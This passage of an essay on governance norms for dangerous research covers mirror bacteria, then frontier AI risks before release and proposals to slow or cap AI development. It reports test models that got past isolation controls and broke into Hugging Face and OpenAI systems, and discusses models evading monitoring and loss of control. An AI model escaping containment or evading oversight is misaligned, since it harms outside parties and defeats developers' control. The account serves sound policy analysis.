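Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Life on Earth almost always uses the same form of each. Its proteins are made of left-handed amino acids, and its DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. It would not arise naturally from existing life, so somebody would have to build it.

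In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should make mirror bacteria. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) explained that immune defences often recognise microbes by the shape of their molecules, so they might largely fail to notice bacteria whose molecules are reversed. Mirror bacteria might then infect people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment with few natural enemies. A 300-page technical report accompanied the article. In the report's worst case, as McCarty and Moorhouse summarise it in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, the bacteria spread around the world, cause fatal infections and drive some plant and animal species to extinction.

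All of this is inference from how ordinary bacteria and immune systems behave. Nobody can test a mirror bacterium without making one, and the first test might itself cause an accident. The 38 scientists concluded that without strong evidence of safety, people should not create mirror organisms at all.

Several of them were giving up something they had wanted. Kate Adamala, the first-named author, had worked towards mirror cells. Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* reports that she now fears irreversible ecological damage and loss of life. She could list the remaining steps and thought they were achievable with enough money and effort. The other signatories included two Nobel laureates, Jack Szostak and Gregory Winter, and the genome pioneer Craig Venter. Two signatories wrote in Think Global Health that mirror bacteria could be 10 to 30 years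 away. *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives a wider range of 10 to 50 years alongside comments from Szostak.

The League of Nations found no way to persuade scientists to publish their discoveries about poison gas. With heritable genome editing and mirror bacteria, nobody outside the field had to persuade the scientists.

The scientists asked for a wide discussion, and it began quickly. *Planetary Protection & Biosafety* listed meetings planned for 2025, including at the University of Manchester and the National University of Singapore, to examine the findings and discuss how to prevent the risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells in 2025. In June 2026, *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) found some of the scientists still pushing to ban or heavily restrict the research. Governments have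 moved more slowly. In November, Glickstein (2026) wrote *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* for officials who might be new to the subject.

### Where to stop

The main objection to a ban is that it could also stop useful chemistry. The body's enzymes have trouble breaking down mirror-image molecules, so a drug made from them might last longer in a patient. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, adds that mirror molecules could lead to more effective medicines and tell scientists something about the nature of life. The same resistance to enzymes is part of what makes mirror bacteria frightening. But a molecule can't reproduce, and the 38 scientists did not ask anyone to stop making mirror molecules.

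One possible place to draw the line is at the living cell. Chemists could make any mirror molecule, as long as nobody assembled a cell that could grow and divide. This rule is simple to state and protects the most research. But researchers could lawfully make all the parts, leaving only a short step for anyone willing to assemble the cell.

Some researchers would therefore stop earlier, before building a mirror ribosome. Ribosomes are the structures that build proteins in a cell. Some chemists want a mirror version because it would let them produce long mirror proteins, which they now have to assemble laboriously from small pieces. It would also bring a mirror cell much closer. Stopping before the ribosome would be safer, but chemists would have to give up useful work to prevent something that may be decades away.

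The weapons treaties offer little help with this choice. Their general purpose criterion would allow a biologist to build a mirror bacterium out of curiosity, though it would be just as dangerous as one built for a weapon. A rule against mirror bacteria therefore has to forbid making them for any reason.

### How scientists enforce a norm

Withholding funding is the most obvious way to control this research. China's national science foundation refuses to pay for heritable editing, and the US government does not fund any research on human embryos. But the American policy has left the field to a funder with a commercial interest in the outcome. Egli's next experiments will have support from Nucleus Genomics, which screens embryos and has advertised on the New York subway with the slogan "have your best baby".

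Withholding funding should work better against mirror bacteria, because creating them would need large investments over many years and lead to no obvious product that a company could sell. Adamala and colleagues asked funders to make clear that they would not support attempts to create such bacteria. A wealthy individual or a government could still pay for the work.

Journals have less power than they once did. Huang found another journal in 2015, He Jiankui announced the twins without a published paper, and Egli's group posted its study online before a journal had accepted it. Still, a scientist who can't publish gets less credit, which matters a great deal to anyone seeking a university post.

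Professional societies have tried to combine these pressures. In May 2025 three organisations for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing. They proposed measures such as denying academic and financial rewards to researchers who ignored the moratorium and restricting their access to equipment and materials (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). In November, with the startups in the news, they went further and urged regulators, funders, editors and societies to "deny legitimacy and recognition" to anyone who pursued heritable editing outside established rules (ISCT, *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, 2025).

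These organisations' members develop somatic treatments, and they worry that a scandal over gene-edited babies would damage public trust in all genetic medicine. This self-interest probably makes their opposition more durable, since they would still have a reason to object if they changed their minds about the ethics.

Patents give the norm some legal force without a new law. Written licences from the Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts where scientists developed base editing, forbid any use for human germline modification. But non-profit and government laboratories need no written licence for internal research.

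Criminal law is the strongest deterrent, but it applies country by country. Berry suggested implanting edited embryos abroad and thought a well-funded team could do it in 12 to 24 months. The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive was considering the United Arab Emirates for its experiments. Tie has promised to operate only in the United States, but the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and "Frankenstein's" Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* says she hopes to get around the federal restrictions with state "Right to Try" laws, which give some patients access to unapproved treatments. The American restriction also lapses unless Congress renews it every year. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science policy at Arizona State University, credits it with having "held a line" while the debate continues.

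The norm against mirror bacteria has much less law behind it. For now it relies mainly on agreement among the few people who could make them. In November, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) described some progress on detecting the organisms. Detection might help contain an escape, but the norm would already have failed by then.

### Why mirror bacteria were easier to give up

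The lack of near-term profit explains much of scientists' willingness to renounce mirror bacteria. No patients are waiting for them, and the field's useful products are molecules that researchers can make without them, so scientists could give up the bacteria and keep most of what they valued. By contrast, some parents want heritable editing, fertility clinics could offer it, and investors hope to sell it.

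The Harvard geneticist George Church's position on both technologies fits this explanation. He signed the warning about mirror life, and he also spoke by video at the Berkeley meeting on embryo editing, where Berry praised a list he had compiled of gene variants associated with desirable traits. It would be hard to argue that Church is simply more cautious than other biologists. He may well also judge the dangers differently, since an edited child could not infect anyone, while a mirror bacterium might threaten everybody, including the scientist who made it.

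The field of mirror-life research was also small. A few dozen people could include many of those whose skills the project would need, and they could confer before competitors entered. By contrast, thousands of laboratories use CRISPR, and fertility clinics all over the world can transfer an embryo. He Jiankui needed only a small team. Nobody could build a mirror cell that cheaply with today's methods, so an attempt would be harder to hide and easier to stop by withholding funding.

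A clear final step also helped, because scientists could agree not to take it before they had decided which of the earlier steps were acceptable. It can't be enough by itself, since heritable editing has an equally clear final step and He Jiankui took it anyway.

Timing may matter as much as any of these. The 38 scientists spoke at least a decade before anyone could make the organism, when few careers and no companies depended on it. That made restraint easy, but it also leaves their agreement untested. If chemists get close to a mirror ribosome, some of them will have grants, patents and perhaps promising drugs to lose. A government that wanted the organism could also recruit people who had not joined the agreement.

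## Frontier AI: how harm could come before anyone uses the system

Companies already build and sell access to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Their early safety policies concentrated on testing a model before public release, much as a carmaker crash-tests a car before selling it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), a post by a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, argues that this comparison is misleading. An unsold car threatens hardly anyone outside the factory, but a thief could steal an unreleased AI model, an employee could secretly misuse it, or it could act on goals its developers never intended. METR would rather treat AI companies like laboratories that study dangerous pathogens, which must take strong security measures long before anyone uses the results.

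### From training to release

During training, a program adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model is good at predicting text. Developers usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the program strengthens whatever led to success. Many of these tasks involve running code, so the model acts on computers before it is finished. If it has learned something its developers didn't want, it could start doing damage during training.

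A model's weights are also a file that someone can copy. METR points out that this makes training a model harder to reverse than using one. A company can end the risks of a service by switching it off, but a thief can still take the weights for as long as the company keeps them.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those engineers write for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI calls that an aspiration for now because the behavior of each more capable model is hard to predict.

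Internal testers check what the model can do, including whether it can help with weapons or break into computers. To measure this properly, they often remove the safeguards that a public version would have. A company may therefore run the most dangerous form of a model months before customers get the safer one.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside its own organisation. Engineers give the model real work and access to real systems, such as the code that trains the next model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the British organisation Apollo Research, expected the most advanced future systems to be used internally first and said that some might never be released. A company that can automate its researchers' work makes faster progress by using a model itself than by selling it, and competitors and regulators see less of its work.

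Misuse becomes the main worry once a company releases a model to outsiders. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes how the company isolates models during research, tests and monitors their behaviour during internal deployment, and adds protection against misuse at scale when it releases them. Most of the precautions before release guard against harm from the model itself.

In practice the stages overlap, and a company may have several models at different stages. METR tried to account for this in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine the AI agents they used internally. (Agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own.) METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk that such agents might start running outside their developers' control. The report concluded that examining a whole company at regular intervals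 was much more promising than judging one model on its release day.

### A test that reached another company

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. To measure the models' full hacking ability, OpenAI had reduced their safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) later disclosed that one of the models was a research prototype that it had never intended to release and had since deactivated and encrypted.

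Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the models had also entered other companies' environments. A monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI on 27 June, but the company failed to act on that alert and several other signs.

Like the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, this was an accident in the developer's own work that affected outsiders. A use norm forbids employing a system against someone. OpenAI ran the models, so in one sense they were in use, but nobody employed them against Hugging Face. A law requiring safety tests before public release would not have covered the prototype either, because OpenAI had no plans to release it.

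The incident fell well short of a catastrophe. The models reached some of Hugging Face's internal datasets and credentials, and there are no reports that anyone was hurt. Experts told Fortune (2026) that it was far from the worst misbehaviour that safety researchers worry about, partly because OpenAI had deliberately weakened the safeguards. The weakened safeguards are a fair reason not to expect the same from an ordinary public model, but they are less reassuring about development, because weakening safeguards is a normal part of testing.

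The ability that OpenAI was testing for has also improved. In September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. With the right tools, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra with stronger safeguards, but the model had this ability before its developers measured it.

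### Theft

When someone steals a model, the thief decides to do something wrong but the developer does not. The developer may have followed every rule about how to sell and use the model. Pre-release tests barely help, because they measure what customers can do with a version that has safeguards, and a thief with the weights can remove them.

AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* lists several breaches. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers design models. In January 2025 security researchers found a way into databases belonging to the Chinese company DeepSeek. That July a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models at Elon Musk's company xAI. Google has described the protection for one of its 2025 models as in line with the second of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute.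 The higher levels are meant to protect against organised criminals, insiders and foreign intelligence services.

None of these breaches is publicly known to have led to the theft of a leading model's weights, but they suggest that a government that badly wanted a model could probably get one. For the purpose of setting a norm, this risk resembles that of a nerve gas stockpile, because it comes from possessing the thing and lasts as long as the owner keeps it.

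### AI that speeds up its own development

AI companies increasingly use their models to build the next ones. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October its agents finished, without human intervention, 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that the agents succeeded at most tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed three-quarters of those that involved writing code to serve models.

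Part of the rise may come from researchers learning which jobs to hand over. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) raises this possibility and reports staff complaints about the agents' research judgement and "AI slop". Staff OpenAI interviewed credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said the company's coding agent, Codex, helped produce key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. In a survey of 101 people at the company, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40 percent of their team's headcount in return for three months with frontier agents.

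Anthropic's own index showed its model Claude leading 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Leading meant completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the index, which is a reason for caution.

The most independent evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance explains about 80 percent of the acceleration. The 1.9 figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks,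 and drops to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models.

Faster research could bring useful products sooner, but *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) describes two ways in which it could become dangerous. Competition may push companies to hand most of their software research to agents, until people no longer follow the work well enough to notice an accident or sabotage. Capabilities may also grow so quickly that safety measures designed for one model are too weak for the next. Both could happen without anyone wanting a bad outcome, for example if a manager approves a little more delegation each month because it worked well the month before.

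The developers themselves take the danger seriously. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that AI able to build its own successors might increase the risk of people losing control of it. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

Anthropic's threshold for saying that AI has dramatically accelerated its progress is roughly twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much. In November 2026 it told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks it already has (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed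 with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

Outsiders can't settle such questions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. That is a sensible precaution, but it leaves the public relying on a summary of evidence it can't see to judge a risk that arises before any product exists.

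### Power for whoever has it first

A company or government with a much better system than anyone else's might gain an enormous advantage in research, hacking or politics without releasing it. METR doubts that society wants a few individuals to decide in secret how to use such a system. Stix and colleagues also worry about power becoming concentrated this way, and think internal deployment makes that concentration easier to hide.

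There is less evidence for this danger than for the others. Companies keep some models to themselves, but nobody has shown that a company used an unreleased model to seize power. The danger also differs from an accident because someone has to decide to exploit the advantage. That person would be a user in the ordinary sense, so a norm against using AI to dominate others would apply. But the only people able to object at the time might be that person's colleagues, as in the Soviet germ laboratories.

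### The case for regulating use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known case against this view in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society as electricity did, over decades and through many separate decisions about how to use it. A better model in a laboratory does not affect a hospital until someone builds a product from it and the hospital buys that product and changes how its staff work. In their view, most of AI's benefits and harms appear when organizations adopt it in this way.

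One example is a tool that the software company Epic sold to American hospitals for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but when outside researchers checked it in a hospital, it missed two-thirds of cases and gave many false alarms. A rule requiring hospitals to check such tools on their own wards would have protected those patients better than any inspection of the company's laboratory.

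Narayanan and Kapoor argue that email providers are better placed than AI models to defend against deliberate misuse such as email fraud. The same persuasive email could be advertising or the bait in a fraud, and the request to the model often doesn't show which, but the email provider can see the suspicious link. They also think restrictions on who may build AI would be hard to enforce as costs fall, and would concentrate the technology in a few hands, which is one of the dangers that supporters of restrictions want to avoid.

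Narayanan and Kapoor respond to fears about losing control by distinguishing capability from power. They argue that even a very capable system can do little unless people give it money, passwords or machinery, and organisations have reasons not to do so until it has proved reliable. If the system tended to deceive or disobey, this would probably show in small failures first, and people could then respond with familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and limits on access. They regard catastrophic misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its makers never intended, as the most speculative of the risks.

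This is a strong argument about most of what AI does today. METR accepts part of it, acknowledging in its post that testing before release can prevent many harms, such as customers using a model for cybercrime. The Hugging Face incident also fits the expectation that small failures will come first. A monitoring tool worked, and better attention to its alerts might have stopped the models earlier.

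But the incident also exposes a weak point. Nobody had to trust the models before they could do damage, because researchers were running them to find out what they could do. A company also has less reason to be careful with access when it uses agents for its own research, because it benefits from the speed at once while outsiders bear part of the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adoption describes hospitals and banks well, but the median OpenAI researcher was already using $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026.

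The two camps are closer than this suggests. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote an article with several *AI 2027* authors, whose scenario describes AI improving itself very quickly and its makers losing control. They agreed that a secret intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself inside a company, would be bad, and that governments should watch for one. They still disagreed about how likely it was. Evidence since then has shifted somewhat towards the view in *AI 2027*. AI now appears to speed up AI research, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop this from continuing over the next year. It is still uncertain whether better scores on well-defined tasks will lead to control over anything outside the company.

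The table sorts the main harms by whose choice could prevent them.

| Harm | Does it need a release? | Who could prevent it | Better explained by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud or hacking by customers | Yes | Customers, platforms and the police, with help from developers | The case for regulating use |
| A faulty tool in a hospital or bank | Yes | The organisation that adopts it and the company that sells it | The case for regulating use |
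| A model causing damage during training or testing | No | The developer | The case for acting before release |
| Theft of an unreleased model | No | The developer, through security | The case for acting before release |
| Insiders misusing a secret model | No | The insiders and their colleagues | Partly both, since someone decides to use it |
| Loss of control after AI speeds up AI research | No | The developer, and governments if they know about it | Disputed |

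The harms in the upper rows are much better documented and already affect many people. The harms in the lower rows could be much larger, but the evidence for them consists of one serious incident, some breaches and a measured acceleration. A government could reasonably regulate both, since a rule for hospitals doesn't interfere with a rule for laboratories.

### What the law requires before release

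Three sets of rules partly cover the development of frontier AI. One is the European Union's AI Act, which has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will, which can be long before release. It must also assess risks from the model's development as well as its sale and use, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to meet these duties. Its signatories promise to assess risks throughout a model's life, including the risk of losing control of the model.

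The Act is still a law about products, however. It excludes research, testing and development on a model before the developer puts it on the European market, so its duties apply during development mainly to models that a company means to sell there. A company that kept a model for its own research might have very few obligations to the Commission.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals with this gap more directly. It defines catastrophic risk to include harm from developing or storing a frontier model as well as from deploying it. Developers with revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing such risks, including those from internal use and from a model evading oversight. They must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of their assessments of internal use. The law protects certain employees who report serious dangers, which matters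 because hardly anyone else can observe a model before its release.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The Hugging Face incident may not qualify. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count without any injury, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Lawyers could disagree about whether a hacking test is designed to provoke that kind of deception.

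New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, though a company could still have trained the same model and used it internally. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law, and the amendments removed the ban on deployment. The act now mostly requires developers to publish plans and report incidents, with a reporting deadline of 72 hours, which is shorter than California's.

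None of these laws forbids a company from training a model on the grounds that the model is too dangerous. They mostly require developers to describe the risks, follow their own plans and report certain failures. These requirements give officials a better chance of learning about trouble before release, but the company still decides whether to continue.

### Whom a norm would have to restrain

A norm against harmful uses of AI could restrain an army considering an autonomous attack or a customer planning a fraud. It would do little about a model that causes damage during a test, because nobody is deciding whether to use the model for harm. The relevant choices come earlier, when a manager starts a training run, weakens safeguards for an evaluation or gives agents access to the company's own code.

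A norm that covered those choices would be a development norm, though it need not be a ban. Under such a norm, it could be disgraceful to train a powerful model without adequate security, or to ignore an alert from a monitoring tool, while the research itself remained respectable. Some people want to forbid certain systems altogether. Either way, the norm would have to apply to developers. The break-in at Hugging Face would have happened even if everyone who buys access to OpenAI's models had sworn never to harm anyone with them.

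## Frontier AI: proposals to forbid development, and whether stigma could support them

Since October 2025, campaigners, researchers and the heads of AI companies have proposed limits on developing frontier AI. Some proposals would forbid development beyond a certain point. The ones with the most support inside the companies would slow development or attach conditions to it.

### A ban and a treaty to enforce it

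The simplest proposal is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and there is "strong public buy-in". According to Scher and colleagues, tens of thousands of people have signed it. The statement doesn't explain how anyone could tell that a company was developing superintelligence before the company had succeeded.

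Scher and colleagues try to fill that gap in a draft treaty published a month later. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China, which would measure each training run by its total number of arithmetic operations. The treaty would prohibit runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. The treaty would also limit possession by barring anyone from keeping more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips (which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025), or the equivalent, together outside a monitored facility. People could still use existing AI systems, and inspectors would check whether chips were running an old model or training a new one.

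None of the weapons treaties forbids research, but this draft would forbid some of it, because companies could otherwise keep improving their models with better algorithms while staying under the limit. Checking chips is fairly practical, since frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised ones and very few firms can make them. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers, but research is much harder to check than chips because a better algorithm can begin as an idea on a whiteboard. The experts who studied poison gas in the early 1920s gave up on restricting research for much the same reason.

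Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet, and that it would sacrifice some of AI's benefits, give up the American lead and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They agree that bans are usually a poor way to deal with dangerous technologies, but they defend this one because they think superintelligence could cause human extinction.

### Slowing down instead

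In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might outpace people's ability to understand or control the results, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to stop development. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

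Amodei's proposals have moved to earlier stages of development. In June he wanted releases of models that failed safety tests to be "blocked or reversed", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called on companies to improve their models more slowly. By November he wanted governments to have the power to block training and internal use as well.

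The November essay, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), sets out five principles for a law. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and evaluators with roughly the same access as employees would work inside the companies. Companies could not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability unless safety and security had improved to match. A "speed limit" would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build later ones.

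The waiting period temporarily bans a developer from using a finished model to build the next one, so this restriction on use also limits development. Amodei wants to prevent a chain of AI systems that build their own successors without people understanding what is happening.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Parekh (2026) explains in the newsletter article *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that its staff may still use the new model for safety and security work during the wait. The rule therefore depends partly on purpose, like the biological convention. An engineer might ask the model to find errors in a training program for security reasons, and the corrected program might also train the next model faster.

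These measures would probably cause only short delays. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated their effects with a model of AI progress. A wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. A 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks. Anthropic has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, but Lifland estimates that this will delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days, since other research continues in the meantime. Lifland's estimates are all medians of very uncertain forecasts.

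Lifland would rather pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) also wants development to stop. He compares the industry to a car driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down doesn't help much if nobody knows where the edge is. Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely.

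In November OpenAI's chief scientist also proposed a limit. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wants developers to measure how well their models predict text and to stop at a level they agree on among themselves until they can monitor AI systems better. His proposal is closer to a development norm than the employees' letter is, though the stop would be temporary and voluntary.

| Proposal | What it would forbid | What could continue |
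|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence, until two conditions hold | Other AI development |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | Training above 10^24 operations, some research, and possession of many chips outside monitored sites | Use of existing AI, and smaller training runs |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Nothing yet | All development, while governments prepare ways to slow it |
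| Pachocki's common limits, November 2026 | Developing models past an agreed level before reaching a safety milestone | Development below that level |
| Amodei's principles, November 2026 | Training, internal use or release that the government blocks, and early use of a new model to improve its successors | Development that passes the tests |

### One training run under two rules

Suppose a company plans to train a model on 10,000 H100 chips and sincerely intends it to be a research assistant that helps find new medicines. If AI training were judged by the general purpose criterion in the chemical and biological weapons conventions, under which legality depends on purpose, the training run would be lawful because medicine is a peaceful purpose.

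A competitor then carries out an identical run to win more customers, which is also a peaceful purpose. If this way of training produces a model that evades its developers' control, both companies have one, whatever they intended. A criminal gang trains a small model to write fraudulent emails. The test would stop the gang because its purpose is hostile, although its model is far too weak to escape anyone's control. The same test would allow both large runs, whether or not they were safe.

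A purpose test suits chlorine because chlorine is dangerous mainly when someone wants to release it as a weapon. But a trained model can be dangerous because of what it has learned, just as a mirror bacterium would be dangerous because of its biology.

The draft treaty's cap ignores purpose and counts operations. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision that developers commonly use for training. Assume that the company achieves half of this in practice, or 5 × 10^14. The time it needs to reach the cap is the number of operations divided by the combined speed of its chips:

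10^24 ÷ (10,000 × 5 × 10^14) = 200,000 seconds, or about 2.3 days.

The company would break the treaty on the third day, even if its aim was to cure a disease. The same calculation can be used to find the time for other numbers of chips and other thresholds, including the one at which EU law presumes that a model carries systemic risk.

| Number of H100s | 10^22 operations (approval needed above this) | 10^24 (forbidden above this) | 10^25 (EU threshold) |
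|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14 days | 4 years | 40 years |
| 10,000 | 33 minutes | 2.3 days | 23 days |
| 100,000 | 3 minutes | 5.6 hours | 2.3 days |

The row for 16 chips shows why the draft limits possession. Someone who stayed within that limit would need four years to break the main cap, which is probably too slow to be worth trying. But they would need only about two weeks to secretly carry out a run that required approval. If a government hid 16 chips at each of 100 sites and managed to train one model across all of them, it could also reach the main cap in two weeks. Slow connections between the sites would make this harder, and the treaty's authorities would be tracking chip sales.

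The cap is clear, but it is only a rough guide to danger. It would prohibit an enormous weather model as well as an enormous general-purpose one, while a small model designed to help make toxins could fall well below it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, which is why they chose a low limit. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the draft would allow.

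Algorithmic progress is a bigger problem for the cap. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, a company could match DeepSeek-R1 without breaking the cap after about 15 months. Members can change the thresholds under the draft, so they could lower the cap. To keep the ability attainable under it constant, they would have to lower it to 10^23 after about two years. Someone with 16 chips could do that much computation in under five months, so the members would have to tighten the limit on chips too.

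The research limits are meant to prevent this, but they are the hardest part of the treaty to check. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a cap on computation alone would not even pause AI development, because developers could still make progress through better data and algorithms.

### Measuring the model instead of the chips

There are signs that progress now depends less on the number of chips. OpenAI has published how well 13 of its models, going back to 2022, predict the same set of OpenAI's code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the models' prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) thinks that a very large part of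 the acceleration in AI research comes from using computation more efficiently. If so, counting operations will miss much of the acceleration.

Pachocki's limit is based on the result of training instead. A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens and gives a probability, p, to each possible next token. Its loss is the average of −log p over the tokens that came next, so a model that predicts well has a low loss. Researchers also call the loss log-perplexity. With natural logarithms, which are standard, a model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

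Pachocki expects models to gain further transformative abilities when their loss on OpenAI's test falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, but says he doesn't know which. Companies would agree not to pass a chosen limit until they had reached a specific safety milestone, such as a replacement for the current practice of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning.

The companies would first need a common scale, since they split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, warns that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 69, the one that splits it into 100 tokens has a loss of 0.69 per token. The one that splits it into 150 has a loss of 0.46 and appears much closer to a dangerous level. Measuring error per character would correct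 this, but the companies would also have to use the same test text, and OpenAI's comes from its private code.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal on 4 December and published the company's own loss curve in return. But Kaplan thinks loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss describes a model after its first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches it to write code and solve scientific problems. A company might therefore stay within a limit on loss and still make its model much more capable.

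Any such number is a less natural boundary than the one scientists drew around heritable genome editing, where a doctor either transfers an edited embryo or doesn't. A model doesn't obviously become dangerous at any particular moment in training. An arbitrary number can still be good enough for a law, and societies enforce plenty of them, such as speed limits. But it is less likely to inspire disgust, and it is hard to imagine people shunning an engineer because a training run used 1.1 × 10^24 operations instead of 0.9 × 10^24.

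### How stigma might slow development

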